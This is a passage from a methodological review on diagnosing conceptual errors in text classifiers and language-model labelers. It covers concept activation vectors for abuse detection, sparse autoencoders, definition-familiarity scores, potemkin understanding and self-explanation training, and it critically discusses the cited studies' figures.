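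Negative emotion is neither sufficient nor necessary for abuse. A sentence that calls a group oppressed contains a negative word without abusing anyone, and an offensive joke may contain no negative words. But negative emotion is still evidence of abuse, since replacing "disgusting" in an insult can make the sentence harmless. This makes it different from a shortcut such as using mentions of the police to identify protests, since police aren't part of what "protest" means. The classifier should use negative emotion as evidence, and its misconception is to treat that evidence as decisive regardless of the rest of the sentence.

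Few concepts are completely sufficient for a label, so sufficiency is usually a matter of degree. Suppose that, of the posts on a website that express negative emotion, 30% are abusive under the codebook but the classifier labels 85% as abuse. The classifier is treating negative emotion as nearly sufficient for the label. Many of the posts it wrongly labels are likely to be from people describing discrimination against them, because those posts often express negative emotion.

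A TCAV score alone can't show that a concept is enough to trigger a label. A score of 1 means a tiny step toward the concept raises the "abuse" logit for every test text, but it doesn't show that any of those texts would cross the threshold for "abuse".

### Explicit and implicit abuse

An earlier study, *Improving Generalizability in Implicitly Abusive Language Detection with Concept Activation Vectors* (Nejadgholi, Fraser and Kiritchenko, 2022), used TCAV to find out why abuse classifiers trained before the COVID-19 pandemic missed much of the anti-Asian abuse that came with it. The researchers trained RoBERTa on two older datasets, one of Wikipedia comments and one of tweets, and tested both classifiers on two sets of pandemic tweets. About 85% of the abusive tweets in COVID-HATE were explicit, meaning that a reader could recognise the insult or profanity without knowing about the pandemic,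 compared with only about 8% in the East Asian Prejudice data. An implicit example was "it is not covid 19 but wuhanvirus".

The Wikipedia classifier's F1 was 0.69 on COVID-HATE and 0.27 on East Asian Prejudice. Part of this gap comes from the smaller share of abusive tweets in the second dataset, which tends to lower F1. The chance that the classifier scores a random abusive tweet above a random harmless one doesn't depend on that share. It was 0.74 on COVID-HATE and 0.64 on East Asian Prejudice, a smaller gap.

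For each concept, the researchers chose 100 example tweets and made 1,000 vectors, each the average of five examples. They calculated TCAV scores on 2,000 random tweets. The table shows the average scores.

| Classifier's training data | Explicit anti-Asian abuse | Implicit, from East Asian Prejudice | Implicit, from COVID-HATE | General hate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.75 |
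| Pre-pandemic tweets | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.60 |
| East Asian Prejudice | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.00 |

The older classifiers were sensitive to explicit abuse but not reliably to implicit abuse, which matches their results on the two datasets. The classifier trained on the East Asian Prejudice dataset was not sensitive to general hate, which isn't a misconception because its label covers only hostility toward East Asian people and institutions.

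Vectors made from random tweets scored 0.00 for all the classifiers, rather than about 0.5. This is probably because each vector was an average of texts, not a difference between two groups. Most random tweets are harmless, so a step toward their average should lower the abuse logit. The researchers had first trained linear classifiers in the usual way, but couldn't reproduce the results because they depended too heavily on the choice of random tweets.

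Averaging also makes the test less informative. If a classifier already labels most of the 100 explicit examples as abuse, a step toward their average will probably raise the abuse logit. Running the classifier on the 100 examples might have led to much the same conclusion.

The researchers also used TCAV to measure how explicit a single tweet is. Their degree of explicitness averages the new tweet's activations with those of two explicit examples:

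v_new = (r₁ + r₂ + r_new) / 3

They repeat this with different pairs of examples and average the TCAV scores. An explicit tweet leaves the score close to 1, while an implicit one should move the vector away from explicit abuse and lower the score. The measure separated implicit from explicit abuse, whereas the classifier's confidence had the same distribution for both. But a harmless tweet should also lower the score, so a low score alone doesn't identify implicit abuse.

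Nejadgholi and colleagues then added the 3,000 East Asian Prejudice tweets with the lowest scores to the Wikipedia training data. The classifier's F1 rose from 0.27 to 0.61 on the East Asian Prejudice test set and stayed at 0.82 on Wikipedia. When they instead added the 4,000 tweets on which the classifier was least confident, the first F1 rose to 0.54 and the second fell to 0.79. The team chose both numbers of tweets by comparing results on the same test set, so both gains are somewhat inflated. With 5,000 added tweets, the two methods performed about equally well on the East Asian Prejudice tweets.

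### Three abuse classifiers and negative emotion

In their 2023 study, Nejadgholi and colleagues tested the suspicion about negative emotion directly. They compared three public RoBERTa classifiers, which they named Jigsaw, Civil Comments and TweetEval after their training data. They began with a challenge set in which every text uses very negative words about a protected group. It contained 140 hateful sentences from HateCheck, such as "[IDENTITY] are disgusting", and 140 that condemn hateful statements, such as "You have to stop calling [IDENTITY] disgusting."

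A moderation team can choose the probability above which a classifier labels a post as abuse. The researchers therefore measured accuracy at every threshold from 0 to 1 and calculated

false sufficiency = 1 − area under the curve of accuracy against threshold

A classifier that gives the hateful and the harmless sentences the same range of probabilities is 50% accurate at any threshold, so its false sufficiency is 0.5. A score near 0 means the classifier separates the two groups at almost every threshold.

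The researchers also calculated two measures from concept vectors, which they call direction and magnitude. Direction is the ordinary TCAV score. Magnitude is the sum of the positive values of S(x) divided by the number of test texts, which would be (0.9 + 0.7 + 0.4) / 4 = 0.5 in the example with four texts. They made the concept examples by putting words for disgust and anger into the template "[group] are [word]". An asterisk marks concept scores that differed significantly from those of random vectors.

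| | False sufficiency | Direction: concept / random | Magnitude: concept / random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | 0.41 | 0.67 / 0.5 | 0.05* / 0.00 |
| Jigsaw | 0.40 | 1.0* / 0.7 | 0.04 / 0.05 |
| TweetEval | 0.50 | 1.0* / 0.7 | 0.15* / 0.01 |

TweetEval did no better than chance on the challenge set and had by far the largest magnitude. The other two classifiers averaged only about 60% accuracy across thresholds. All three labelled most of the harmless sentences as abuse over a wide range of thresholds. Jigsaw had the same direction score as TweetEval but a lower false sufficiency, so direction alone wasn't enough to identify the worst classifier.

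False sufficiency can also be high when a classifier distinguishes the two groups well. Suppose it gives every harmless sentence a probability of 0.90 and every hateful one 0.95. Its accuracy is 100% at thresholds between those values and 50% at all others, so its false sufficiency is 0.475. A threshold of 0.92 would separate these groups perfectly, but no threshold can do so when the groups' probabilities overlap. In this study, TweetEval's probabilities for the two groups overlapped heavily.

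In a second experiment, the researchers tested four emotions separately and replaced the protected groups with other groups, such as doctors and football players. For each emotion, they wrote 40 abusive sentences and 40 harmless ones, such as "[group] were infuriated by the injustice." The table gives false sufficiency first and magnitude second.

| | Disgust | Anger | Sadness | Fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
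| Civil Comments | 0.13 / 0.05 | 0.35 / 0.02 | 0.19 / 0.02 | 0.25 / 0.01 |
| Jigsaw | 0.08 / 0.08 | 0.28 / 0.05 | 0.14 / 0.03 | 0.22 / 0.05 |
| TweetEval | 0.36 / 0.20 | 0.36 / 0.17 | 0.35 / 0.11 | 0.35 / 0.13 |

Nejadgholi and colleagues conclude that the vectors lead to similar conclusions to the challenge set, and prefer them because nobody has to write test sentences. TweetEval is the worst of the three classifiers for every emotion on both measures, but the order of the other two differs. Jigsaw has a larger magnitude than Civil Comments but a lower false sufficiency for all four emotions. Jigsaw and Civil Comments also both have their largest magnitude for disgust, the emotion they handled best on the challenge set.

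A classifier can react strongly to words of disgust and still take account of the rest of the sentence, which would explain this result. Magnitude therefore seems useful for deciding which classifier to investigate first, but it can't replace the test sentences. The researchers say the scores are only good for comparing classifiers, and that finding no false relationship doesn't show that a classifier has none.

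### Clusters of internal representations

TCAV can only test concepts that someone has already thought of. In *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models*, Yu, Dalvi and colleagues (2024) present LACOAT, which searches a classifier's activations for groups that nobody has named.

LACOAT records the model's activations for each word in context across the training texts and groups similar ones into several hundred clusters. To explain a new prediction, it uses gradients to find the words that contributed most and matches each one to a cluster. A language model then describes what the cluster has in common with the new text. In the top layer of a sentiment classifier, the most influential token is usually a marker that represents the whole text rather than a word, so the matching cluster contains whole sentences. For one negative review that BERT had labelled positive, the cluster contained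 both praise and criticism, which suggested that the prediction was unreliable.

Four people judged explanations for 50 predictions, 22 of which were wrong. The clusters helped them understand 44 of the predictions, including 17 of the wrong ones. The language model's descriptions helped with only 17 of the 50, including one of the wrong ones. This limits the descriptions' value for studying misconceptions, which have to be found among the errors.

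To test whether the clusters affected the label, the researchers subtracted the matching cluster's average activations from the text's activations. For a RoBERTa toxicity classifier, this changed 46.44% of the labels, while subtracting random vectors of the same size changed 0.13%. For natural language inference, the figures were 8.83% and 0.55%.

The large difference for toxicity shows that the clusters contain information the classifier uses, but not that it uses the topic a cluster seems to describe. In most top-layer clusters, nearly all texts have the same label. About 95% of RoBERTa's sentiment clusters were at least 90% positive or 90% negative. Subtracting the average of a "toxic" cluster may therefore remove most of what toxic texts have in common. A stricter control would subtract the average of a different cluster with the same label. If that changed as many labels, the topic of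 the original cluster wouldn't explain the result.

### Sparse autoencoders

A single activation often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes the usual remedy, a small additional network that rewrites the activations a as a much longer list z in which most values are zero:

z = σ(W_enc a + b_enc)
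â = W_dec z + b_dec

Here σ is a function that can set values to zero, and â is an attempt to rebuild a from z. Training adjusts the weights W and b to minimise

‖a − â‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations, and the second penalises using many values of z. Each value in z is called a feature. Ideally it responds to one recognisable thing, but training doesn't guarantee this.

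In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) present SAEfarer, a tool that connects a sparse autoencoder's features to a classifier's errors. They tried it on a BERT model that sorts news into world, sports, business, and science or technology. The autoencoder turned each word's 768 activations into 6,144 features, of which only eight could be active at once.

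For each feature, SAEfarer makes a confusion matrix from the texts that activate it. To find out why the classifier labels technology stories as business, a tester can rank the features by how often that error occurs among the texts that activate them. As with word patterns, the tester should then check whether a high-ranking feature is less common in technology stories that the classifier labelled correctly.

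A feature's name may fit only its strongest activations. One feature responded most strongly to nuclear weapons, but its weaker activations covered international conflict in general. Another responded to the Space Shuttle and, more weakly, to the word "shuttled" in a text unrelated to space. Five doctoral students who tried the tool liked the rankings, but some found features they couldn't interpret. When a feature had a high error rate, the short extracts the tool displayed didn't always show whether the classifier or the gold label was wrong. Kerrigan and colleagues also warn that the rankings show correlations, not causes.

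Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, did test whether features cause the model's labels. Their method, ClassifSAE, trains the autoencoder together with a simple classifier that has to reproduce the original model's labels from a small subset of its features. They applied it to seven models and four datasets, covering news topics, film reviews, offensive tweets and tweet sentiment.

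The researchers first replaced the models' activations with versions rebuilt from about 20 features. On average, the seven models kept between 96% and 98% of their original labels. The researchers then switched off one feature at a time and measured the share of labels that changed among the texts where it was active. Measuring the share across all texts would hide the effect of rare features. If a feature is active in 5% of texts and switching it off changes 40% of their labels, only 2% of all labels change.

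| Averages for the seven models | Labels changed | Similarity of the texts that share a feature |
|---|---|---|
| ClassifSAE | 10–18% | 0.35–0.47 |
| Ordinary sparse autoencoder | 2–16% | 0.06–0.31 |
| HI-Concept | 7–34% | 0.06–0.20 |

HI-Concept is an earlier method that trains directly for influence on the label. It usually changed more labels than ClassifSAE, but the texts sharing one of its features were less alike. The features that are easiest to name therefore do not always have the most influence.

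An error by the model Pythia-1B shows how a feature can suggest a misconception. The model labelled a story about Lithuania beating the United States at Olympic basketball as world news. Two sports features were active, but so was a world news feature that responded strongly to the news agency tag "(AFP) AFP". Le Bail and colleagues conclude that this feature led to the wrong label. That is plausible, but the two country names may also have contributed, and the researchers don't report how the model labelled the story without the tag. Removing "AFP" from many sports stories and seeing whether their labels change would be a simple check.

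*ClasSAE* (2026) uses the labels while training the autoencoder to learn which features belong to which class. The resulting features classify texts better and allow more precise interventions, but the autoencoder reconstructs activations somewhat less accurately.

### Checking that a vector means what its name suggests

A concept vector represents whatever distinguishes the concept examples from the comparison texts. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) showed that a vector in an image classifier can combine several related concepts, so one named "striped" might also represent red. In a skin cancer classifier, such overlaps made the results impossible to interpret, and the choice of comparison images substantially changed what a vector meant.

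The same problem could affect the study of negative emotion. Its first set of concept examples were short sentences about protected groups, while the comparison texts were random tweets. The resulting vector might represent mentions of a group, or the form "[group] are [word]", as well as negative emotion. A better comparison would use the same template with neutral words, such as "[group] are tall". Nicolson and colleagues also recommend measuring how similar the vectors for related concepts are. If the vectors for "negative emotion" and "mentions a protected group" point in nearly the same direction, the test can't separate the two concepts.

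Random sampling adds another source of error. Wenkmann and Garreau point out that the same concept might score 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in another. They proved that the variance of a vector falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random texts, and confirmed this on several kinds of data, including film reviews. But the TCAV score often remained unstable even when N was large. For some test texts, S(x) is close to zero, so a slight change in the vector can change its sign. Averaging the scores from several independent runs reduces this instability, because the variance of the average is inversely proportional to the number of runs.

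More random texts won't correct a bad choice of concept examples. If all the examples of negative emotion express disgust, the vector will be precise but represent only disgust. A tester could check for this by building a second vector from examples someone else chose. *FastCAV* (2025) recommends at least 60 examples per concept, based on tests with images.

Results also depend on which layer is used. Nicolson and colleagues found that vectors for the same concept from different layers generally affect a model differently, and they recommend testing several layers. In Le Bail and colleagues' study, features from earlier layers generally reproduced the models' labels less well, probably because those layers had not yet combined information from the whole sentence.

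### Whether the classifier uses the concept

A model's activations can contain information that has no effect on its label. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), for example, describes a toxicity detector made from features that are active much more often on toxic texts than on clean ones. The detector shows that a language model's activations contain information about toxicity, but not that the model would use those features if asked to label a text.

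TCAV's gradient measures a concept's effect on the logit, but only for a tiny step. Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2026) also test larger steps in *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions*. Their method chooses the descriptions of an image, such as "orange mottled plumage", whose directions most increase the logit of the predicted label. They then move the activations by larger amounts, forwards and backwards along these directions, and measure how the classifier's confidence changes. This check is useful because small and large steps can have different effects.

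To test the suspicion about negative emotion, one could subtract that concept's vector from the activations and see which labels change. The results for a hypothetical classifier might look like this, with all vectors the same length and 100 texts in each group.

| Vector subtracted | Harmless texts with negative emotion labelled "abuse" | Abusive texts without negative emotion labelled "abuse" |
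|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 90 |
| Random | 59 | 90 |
| Negative emotion | 18 | 87 |
| Average abusive text minus average harmless text | 5 | 12 |

Subtracting the random vector, an arbitrary change of the same size, has almost no effect. Subtracting the vector for negative emotion removes most of the false alarms but hardly affects the detection of other abuse, which is good evidence that negative emotion was causing the errors. Subtracting the last vector removes even more, but only because the classifier then stops recognising abuse at all. If the vector for negative emotion had produced similar figures, the tester couldn't have separated the effect of emotion from that of the label itself.

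## Asking the model what the label means

The most direct way to find out what a language model takes "protest" to mean is to ask it. This requires only a prompt, not gold labels or access to the model's weights. The tester can then compare the answer with the codebook.

The definition a model gives may differ from the rule it follows when it labels texts. In this invented case, the project uses CAMEO's codebook, which counts labour strikes as protests.

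| Question | Is the codebook in the prompt? | Model's answer | What the answer reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as a protest? | No | Marches and demonstrations, with no mention of strikes | The definition the model produces unaided |
| Do labour strikes count? | Yes | Yes | Whether it can restate the codebook |
| Is this strike report about a protest? | Yes | No | The rule it applies |

Mamaev and colleagues found in their comprehension check that current models can easily restate a codebook. The labels the model assigns are the only direct evidence of M, the learned concept, and the tests of definition adherence showed that even these may depend on the label's name. The unaided definition is useful if it helps to predict the labels.

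### Definition-Specific Familiarity

Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, tested whether it does. They asked nine language models to describe in their own words what content qualifies as, say, toxic, without showing them the definition that the dataset's creators had used. They then measured how similar each model's definition was to the creators' and called this similarity Definition-Specific Familiarity (DSF).

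If a is the embedding of the model's definition and b that of the dataset's, their cosine similarity is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

DSF is the average of this figure over six encoders. The researchers tested the nine models on six datasets of toxic, hateful or offensive posts, for a total of 54 model-dataset pairs. For each pair, they compared DSF with the model's accuracy when the prompt contained only the label's name.

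The correlation was 0.74, but much of it came from differences between datasets. On Jigsaw, a set of forum comments, average DSF was 0.46 and accuracy was 70.5%. On a set of tweets labelled for hate speech, the figures were 0.80 and 90.1%. The forum comments may be harder to label. Jigsaw's definition is also a single sentence, while most of the others list what is included and excluded, so Jigsaw's low DSF may partly reflect the definition's length and format.

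A partial correlation that removes the differences between datasets shows whether, on the same dataset, models with closer definitions were also more accurate. This correlation was 0.41, so DSF accounts for about 17% of the remaining variation in accuracy. Memorisation of the texts doesn't seem to explain the correlation. When Casanova and colleagues gave the models the first 40% of each text and compared their continuations with the original, closer continuations were not associated with higher accuracy.

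When the prompt included the dataset's definition, the partial correlation fell to 0.25 and was no longer statistically significant. The fall is consistent with the models relying less on their own concepts when given a definition, but two correlations from nine models can't establish that they did. With four labelled examples and no definition, the correlation was 0.62.

There are two reasons to treat the 0.41 cautiously. It controls for the dataset but not for the model, and a generally stronger model may both write better definitions and label texts more accurately. The researchers also chose the version of DSF that correlated best with performance, which tends to inflate the result. On two other tasks, detecting irony and subjectivity, the partial correlation was 0.34. DSF may therefore help a project choose which models to try first, but it can't show that a particular model has the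 right concept.

### Whether a better prompt corrects the errors

If a model makes errors because its concept of a label differs from the dataset's, giving it the right definition should correct many of them. Casanova and colleagues tried this on five of the datasets. The table shows average accuracy for the nine models.

| Prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Label name only | 80.3% |
| Correct definition | 82.0% |
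| Four labelled examples | 81.5% |
| Definition and four examples | 81.6% |
| Examples chosen by DSPy, a program that optimises prompts | 80.2% |
| DSPy's examples and the definition | 81.5% |

These small differences hide changes in both directions. The rescue rate is the share of initial errors that a new prompt corrects, and the corruption rate is the share of initially correct answers that it makes wrong. Together they determine the change in accuracy:

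change = rescue rate × share initially wrong − corruption rate × share initially correct

The correct definition changed 11.3% of the labels but raised accuracy by only 1.7 points. Each task had two possible labels, so every change either corrected an error or created one. These averages imply that the definition corrected about 6.5% of all answers and made about 4.8% wrong. The rescue rate was therefore about 33% and the corruption rate about 6%.

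Casanova and colleagues report an overall rescue rate of 34.8%. This figure pools all the new prompts, including five wrong definitions for each dataset, so it doesn't measure how well the correct definition works. The rate for the correct definition alone is close to the overall rate, however.

The models also reported their confidence in each answer, from 0 to 100. New prompts corrected 51.8% of the errors with a confidence between 60 and 70, but only 20.8% of those above 90. The rate was also low for the errors with the lowest confidence. Many of these were fragments of game chat such as "noob", whose meaning depends on a conversation the models weren't given.

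Repeated correction didn't help much. In another experiment, six of the models received examples, then the definition, then a request to reconsider. After all three steps, they had corrected 18.7% of their errors, and 8.5% of those made with high confidence. Their earlier answers stayed visible throughout, which may have made the models more likely to repeat them.

Casanova and colleagues call this resistance "decision stickiness" and attribute it to concepts the models acquired in training. But wrong gold labels would produce the same pattern, because a good model would confidently predict a different label whatever the prompt. The researchers repeated the analysis on a dataset designed to reduce annotators' bias about identity groups, and each model's rescue rate was between 25% and 38%. This makes that bias a less likely explanation, but the labels could be wrong for other reasons. Blind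 re-annotation of the errors that changing the prompt didn't fix would show how many were the model's mistakes.

Prompts also worked better on some tasks than others. For irony and subjectivity, four examples raised average accuracy from 65.1% to 78.8%, while a definition raised it only to 68.5%. The examples corrected 45% of the initial errors.

### Wrong definitions and confidence

The researchers also gave the models definitions from other datasets. Their essay *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels* (2026) illustrates how definitions can differ with the message "you are awful at this". The message may be toxic in an online game, but it isn't hate speech, because it doesn't target a protected group.

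In the next table, bias is the share of texts given the positive label, such as "toxic", minus the share that should have it. The correct definition is the reference point.

| Definition supplied | Scope | Labels changed | Bias, in points | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct definition | Varies | 11.3% | Reference | 88.1% |
| Hate speech, Twitter | Narrow | 23.1% | −12.1 | 88.1% |
| Hate speech, Fox News comments | Narrow | 17.5% | −7.2 | 90.6% |
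| Toxicity, GameTox | Medium | 15.4% | +0.5 | 86.5% |
| Offensive language, OLID | Medium | 10.9% | +5.1 | 89.1% |
| General toxicity, Jigsaw | Broad | 9.2% | +8.8 | 85.0% |
| Gaming toxicity, CONDA | Broad | 13.3% | +13.1 | 88.5% |

Narrow definitions made the models use the positive label too rarely, and broad ones made them use it too often. The Twitter definition changed twice as many labels as the correct definitions did. The models clearly responded to definitions, so they probably didn't keep most of their errors simply because they ignored the prompt. The correct definition may often have matched how a model was already using the label, in which case many of the remaining errors had some other cause.

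Confidence hardly changed, averaging 87.0% with only the label's name and staying between 85% and 91% with every definition. Casanova and colleagues call this a calibration failure, but acknowledge that the scores may reflect confidence that a text fits the definition supplied. Either way, a project can't rely on confidence to detect a wrong definition.

The Fox News definition had an accuracy of 82.6% on the texts for which it is the wrong definition, against 82.0% for the correct definitions. The comparison isn't fair, because the 82.6% leaves out the Fox News comments, which are among the hardest texts in the study.

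A high rescue rate does not necessarily mean higher accuracy either. With the Twitter definition, Mistral-Small-24B corrected 73.7% of its errors but spoiled 21.0% of its correct answers. Its initial error rate averaged 22%. At that rate, out of 1,000 answers it would correct about 162 and spoil about 164.

The nine models date from 2023 to early 2025, and newer ones may respond differently. Most of the evidence concerns toxicity, where developers may have made models hard to redirect for safety reasons. The link between DSF and accuracy is only a correlation. To show that a model's concept causes its errors, researchers would have to change the concept, for example by further training, and see whether the errors changed too.

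### Comparing definitions clause by clause

A DSF score of 0.8 also doesn't show which condition is missing or different, and a difference that reverses many labels may barely affect the score.

Encoders respond strongly to shared topics and wording. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) tested a range of encoders, including three of the six used for DSF. BGE-large, for example, rated "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" as more similar to its negation (0.94) than to a paraphrase (0.89).

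*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) found the same problem in a deployed program meant to detect when rewriting had changed an instruction's meaning. The program missed all 56 changes of meaning in the test. It gave a similarity score of 0.96 to two instructions that differed only in whether to "withhold" or "administer" a drug. Its scores were least informative when "must" became "should" or a quantity changed. Codebooks often differ in these ways, for example in the minimum size of a protest. The test was small, and some other encoders distinguished reversals from paraphrases fairly well when both shared the same number of words with the original.

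A table of conditions avoids this problem. OLID, one of the datasets in Casanova and colleagues' study, defines offensive language to include insults, threats and any swearing. A model might instead define it as language that insults, threatens or demeans a person or group and is meant to hurt them.

| Condition | OLID | Model's definition | Text that would test the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
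| Direct insult | Included | Included | None needed |
| Threat | Included | Included | None needed |
| Veiled insult | Included | Not mentioned | Sarcastic praise of someone's intelligence |
| Swearing at nobody | Included | Excluded, because it has no target | A complaint that the "bloody bus" is late |
| Intent to hurt | Not required | Required | Friends swearing at each other affectionately |

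If the model's labels follow its definition, the model will miss the complaint about the bus. The tester can check this with minimal pairs, made by adding or removing a swear word in 20 such complaints.

A short definition leaves a lot out, so a condition missing from the model's definition may still affect how it applies the label. The tester should ask a follow-up question about each missing condition, such as whether a veiled insult counts. These questions should come after the open one, because they can suggest conditions that the model would not have produced without them. Asking the open question several times in different words also helps, since a condition that appears in only one answer may result from how that question was worded.

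*Untangling Hate Speech Definitions* (Korre, Muti and colleagues, 2024) used a similar method to compare 493 definitions. Three annotators recorded which targets, intentions and acts each one mentioned. In one case, researchers had labelled tweets in Levantine Arabic using a definition that covered gender and sexual orientation. The definitions in the laws of Syria, Jordan and Israel covered neither, and Syria's mentioned only race. The annotators counted a component only if the definition contained that word or one derived from it, so "harm" and "hurt" were different components. A tester who wants to compare meanings needs to treat synonyms as the same component.

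Similar tables don't guarantee similar labels. The Israeli definition shares more targets with the Jordanian one than with the Syrian one. But when Korre and colleagues gave these definitions to Llama 3, its labels under the Israeli definition agreed better with those under the Syrian one (an F1 of 0.75) than with those under the Jordanian one (0.67).

### Correct definitions and wrong applications

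A model can also give a correct definition and then fail to apply it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) names this failure after the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin is said to have built to impress Catherine the Great.

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" argues that a few exam questions can test whether a person understands a concept because people tend to misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get the definition wrong and write faulty haikus too. Let f(x) be 1 if a person or model counts x as a valid use of the concept and 0 if not, and let f* be the correct version. A keystone is a smallest set of questions S such that any person whose f matches f* on S also matches it everywhere. A model has potemkin understanding if its f matches f*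 on S but not everywhere.

The researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. The models' definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. The researchers then asked the models to use the concepts in three ways.

| Task | Example | Error rate after a correct definition |
|---|---|---|
| Classify | Decide whether two words form a slant rhyme | 27.5% |
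| Generate | Construct a game in which a given player has a strictly dominant strategy | 40% |
| Edit | Fill in the missing part of a haiku | 40% |

The paper's classification figure of 0.55 is double the error rate, a scaling that makes 1 equivalent to guessing. A model that defined a concept correctly therefore classified about 72% of the examples correctly, well above chance but much worse than you would expect from its definitions.

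The claim that no person would fail this way has less support. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that someone who understood the concept wouldn't make, but they don't report how people did on the same tasks. Some of the gold labels are also disputable, such as expert judgments about whether a Reddit post shows a psychological bias.

A further test measured how often the models contradicted themselves. Each model wrote an example or a non-example of a concept, then judged in a separate conversation whether what it had written was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in about 2%. But DeepSeek-R1 got about 23% of the classification questions wrong. At least some of its errors may therefore come from a stable but incorrect idea of the concept, although examples that a model writes itself may be easier for it to judge.

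This test is easy to adapt to a codebook label because it needs no gold labels. The tester asks the model to write some reports that count as protests and others that narrowly don't, then has it label each one in a new conversation. If the labels often disagree with what the model was asked to write, its definition can't be a reliable guide to how it labels. Even if they agree, the tester still has to check the definition against the codebook.

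A model can also apply a rule correctly but fail to state it. In *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024) tested models that had learned to classify texts by a simple rule. In one test, GPT-3 could not state 7 of the 10 rules, even after further training on correct explanations. GPT-4 did much better. A poor definition therefore does not prove that a model applies the wrong rule.

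*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) objects to calling such understanding an illusion. In one of Mancoridis and colleagues' examples, GPT-4o correctly explains an ABAB rhyme scheme, writes a verse that doesn't rhyme, and then recognises that two of its words don't rhyme. On the polyphonic view, the model has each ability, but the abilities are poorly connected. Its answers alone can't show whether it lacks the means to apply the rule or has them but doesn't use them. A prompt that makes the model check each condition in turn might help if it has the means, but probably not if it lacks them.

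### How a model acts on a word

Another approach is to ignore the model's definitions and observe how a word affects what it writes. *Uncovering Gaps in How Humans and LLMs Interpret Subjective Language* (Jones, Patrawala and Steinhardt, 2025) does this with TED (thesaurus error detector), which compares the effects of different words on a model's writing with the effects people expect.

For a word w such as "enthusiastic", the model first writes a text o_w from a prompt that includes the word. TED then takes the same prompt without the word, x, and calculates

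e(w) = ∇ log p(o_w | x)

Here p is the probability the model gives to that text, and the gradient is with respect to the embedding of part of the plain prompt. It shows how to change that embedding to make the "enthusiastic" text more likely. TED averages this gradient over 100 prompts to get a vector for the word. Words with similar vectors should change the model's writing in similar ways.

Three annotators then judge whether they would expect a text written to fit one word to fit the other too. TED reports pairs for which all the annotators give the same answer and the model's vectors give a different one. To check a pair, the researchers had the model write with and without being asked to fit the first word, then asked GPT-4 which text fitted the second word better.

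When asked for "enthusiastic" writing, Llama 3 8B produced text that GPT-4 judged more "dishonest" than the plain version in 97% of tests. Asking for "humorous" writing made the text more "inaccurate" in every test. When TED used annotators' judgments, the pairs it found for Llama 3 in this writing task held up in 80% of tests on average, compared with 48% for pairs that annotators considered unlikely and that were chosen without using the model's vectors.

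These results concern writing, and Llama 3 might exaggerate when asked to sound enthusiastic but still label enthusiastic reviews correctly. TED also requires access to the model's weights. For classification, a tester could use a simpler version and have the model label the same posts as hateful or not and, separately, as angry or not. If the two labels coincided much more often for the model than for annotators, the model might be treating anger as a sign of hate.

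### Training a model to explain its own answers

Models might also learn to describe themselves more accurately. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models on explanations they could check by experiment.

One of their experiments used multiple-choice questions with a hint at the end, such as "Hint: B". The researchers ran Qwen3-8B on each question with and without the hint and recorded whether its answer changed. They then trained a copy of Qwen3-8B to predict whether the answer would change and, if so, what the new answer would be. They also trained Llama-3.1-8B to make the same predictions about Qwen3-8B.

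| Model predicting how Qwen3-8B would respond | Entirely correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9% |

The untrained model predicted a change in only 8.6% of cases, although the researchers had chosen questions so that the hint changed about half of the answers. Its explanations would therefore have badly understated the effect of the hints. The gap between the two trained models suggests that Qwen3-8B could use information about itself that Llama-3.1-8B didn't have. Li and colleagues found similar gaps when they trained models to describe what their internal features represent and to predict the effects of changing their activations.

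A project could train a copy of its classifier in the same way. It might delete mentions of the police from several thousand news reports, record which of the classifier's labels changed, and train the copy to predict those changes. This wouldn't require gold labels, because the copy is learning to predict the classifier's labels, whether or not they are correct. The copy could then answer questions such as "Would this still be a protest without the police?"

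Nobody has shown that this works for codebook labels. A hint is a separate line that the researchers can remove, whereas changing who organised a gathering may mean rewriting much of the report. Predicting the effect of one edit is also easier than stating a general rule. The copy might have learned only that deleting the police from a report rarely matters, so it would need testing on kinds of edit that were absent from its training, such as changing a strike into a march. Li and colleagues say that when the stakes are high, people must always check such explanations with more rigorous methods, including experiments that change the input.

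## Correcting a misconception and checking the result

Suppose a classifier leaves labour strikes out of "protest" because its instructions don't mention them. Adding a sentence that says strikes count as protests should then fix most of those errors. Almost any change to a prompt changes some labels, so this improvement is evidence for the diagnosis only if the new sentence fixes more of the errors on strikes than an irrelevant sentence of the same length does.

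A failed correction is harder to interpret, because the diagnosis may be wrong or the model may have ignored the rule. The prompts Casanova and colleagues tried had an overall rescue rate of only 34.8%, so failure is common.

### Replacing the classifiers in 24 papers

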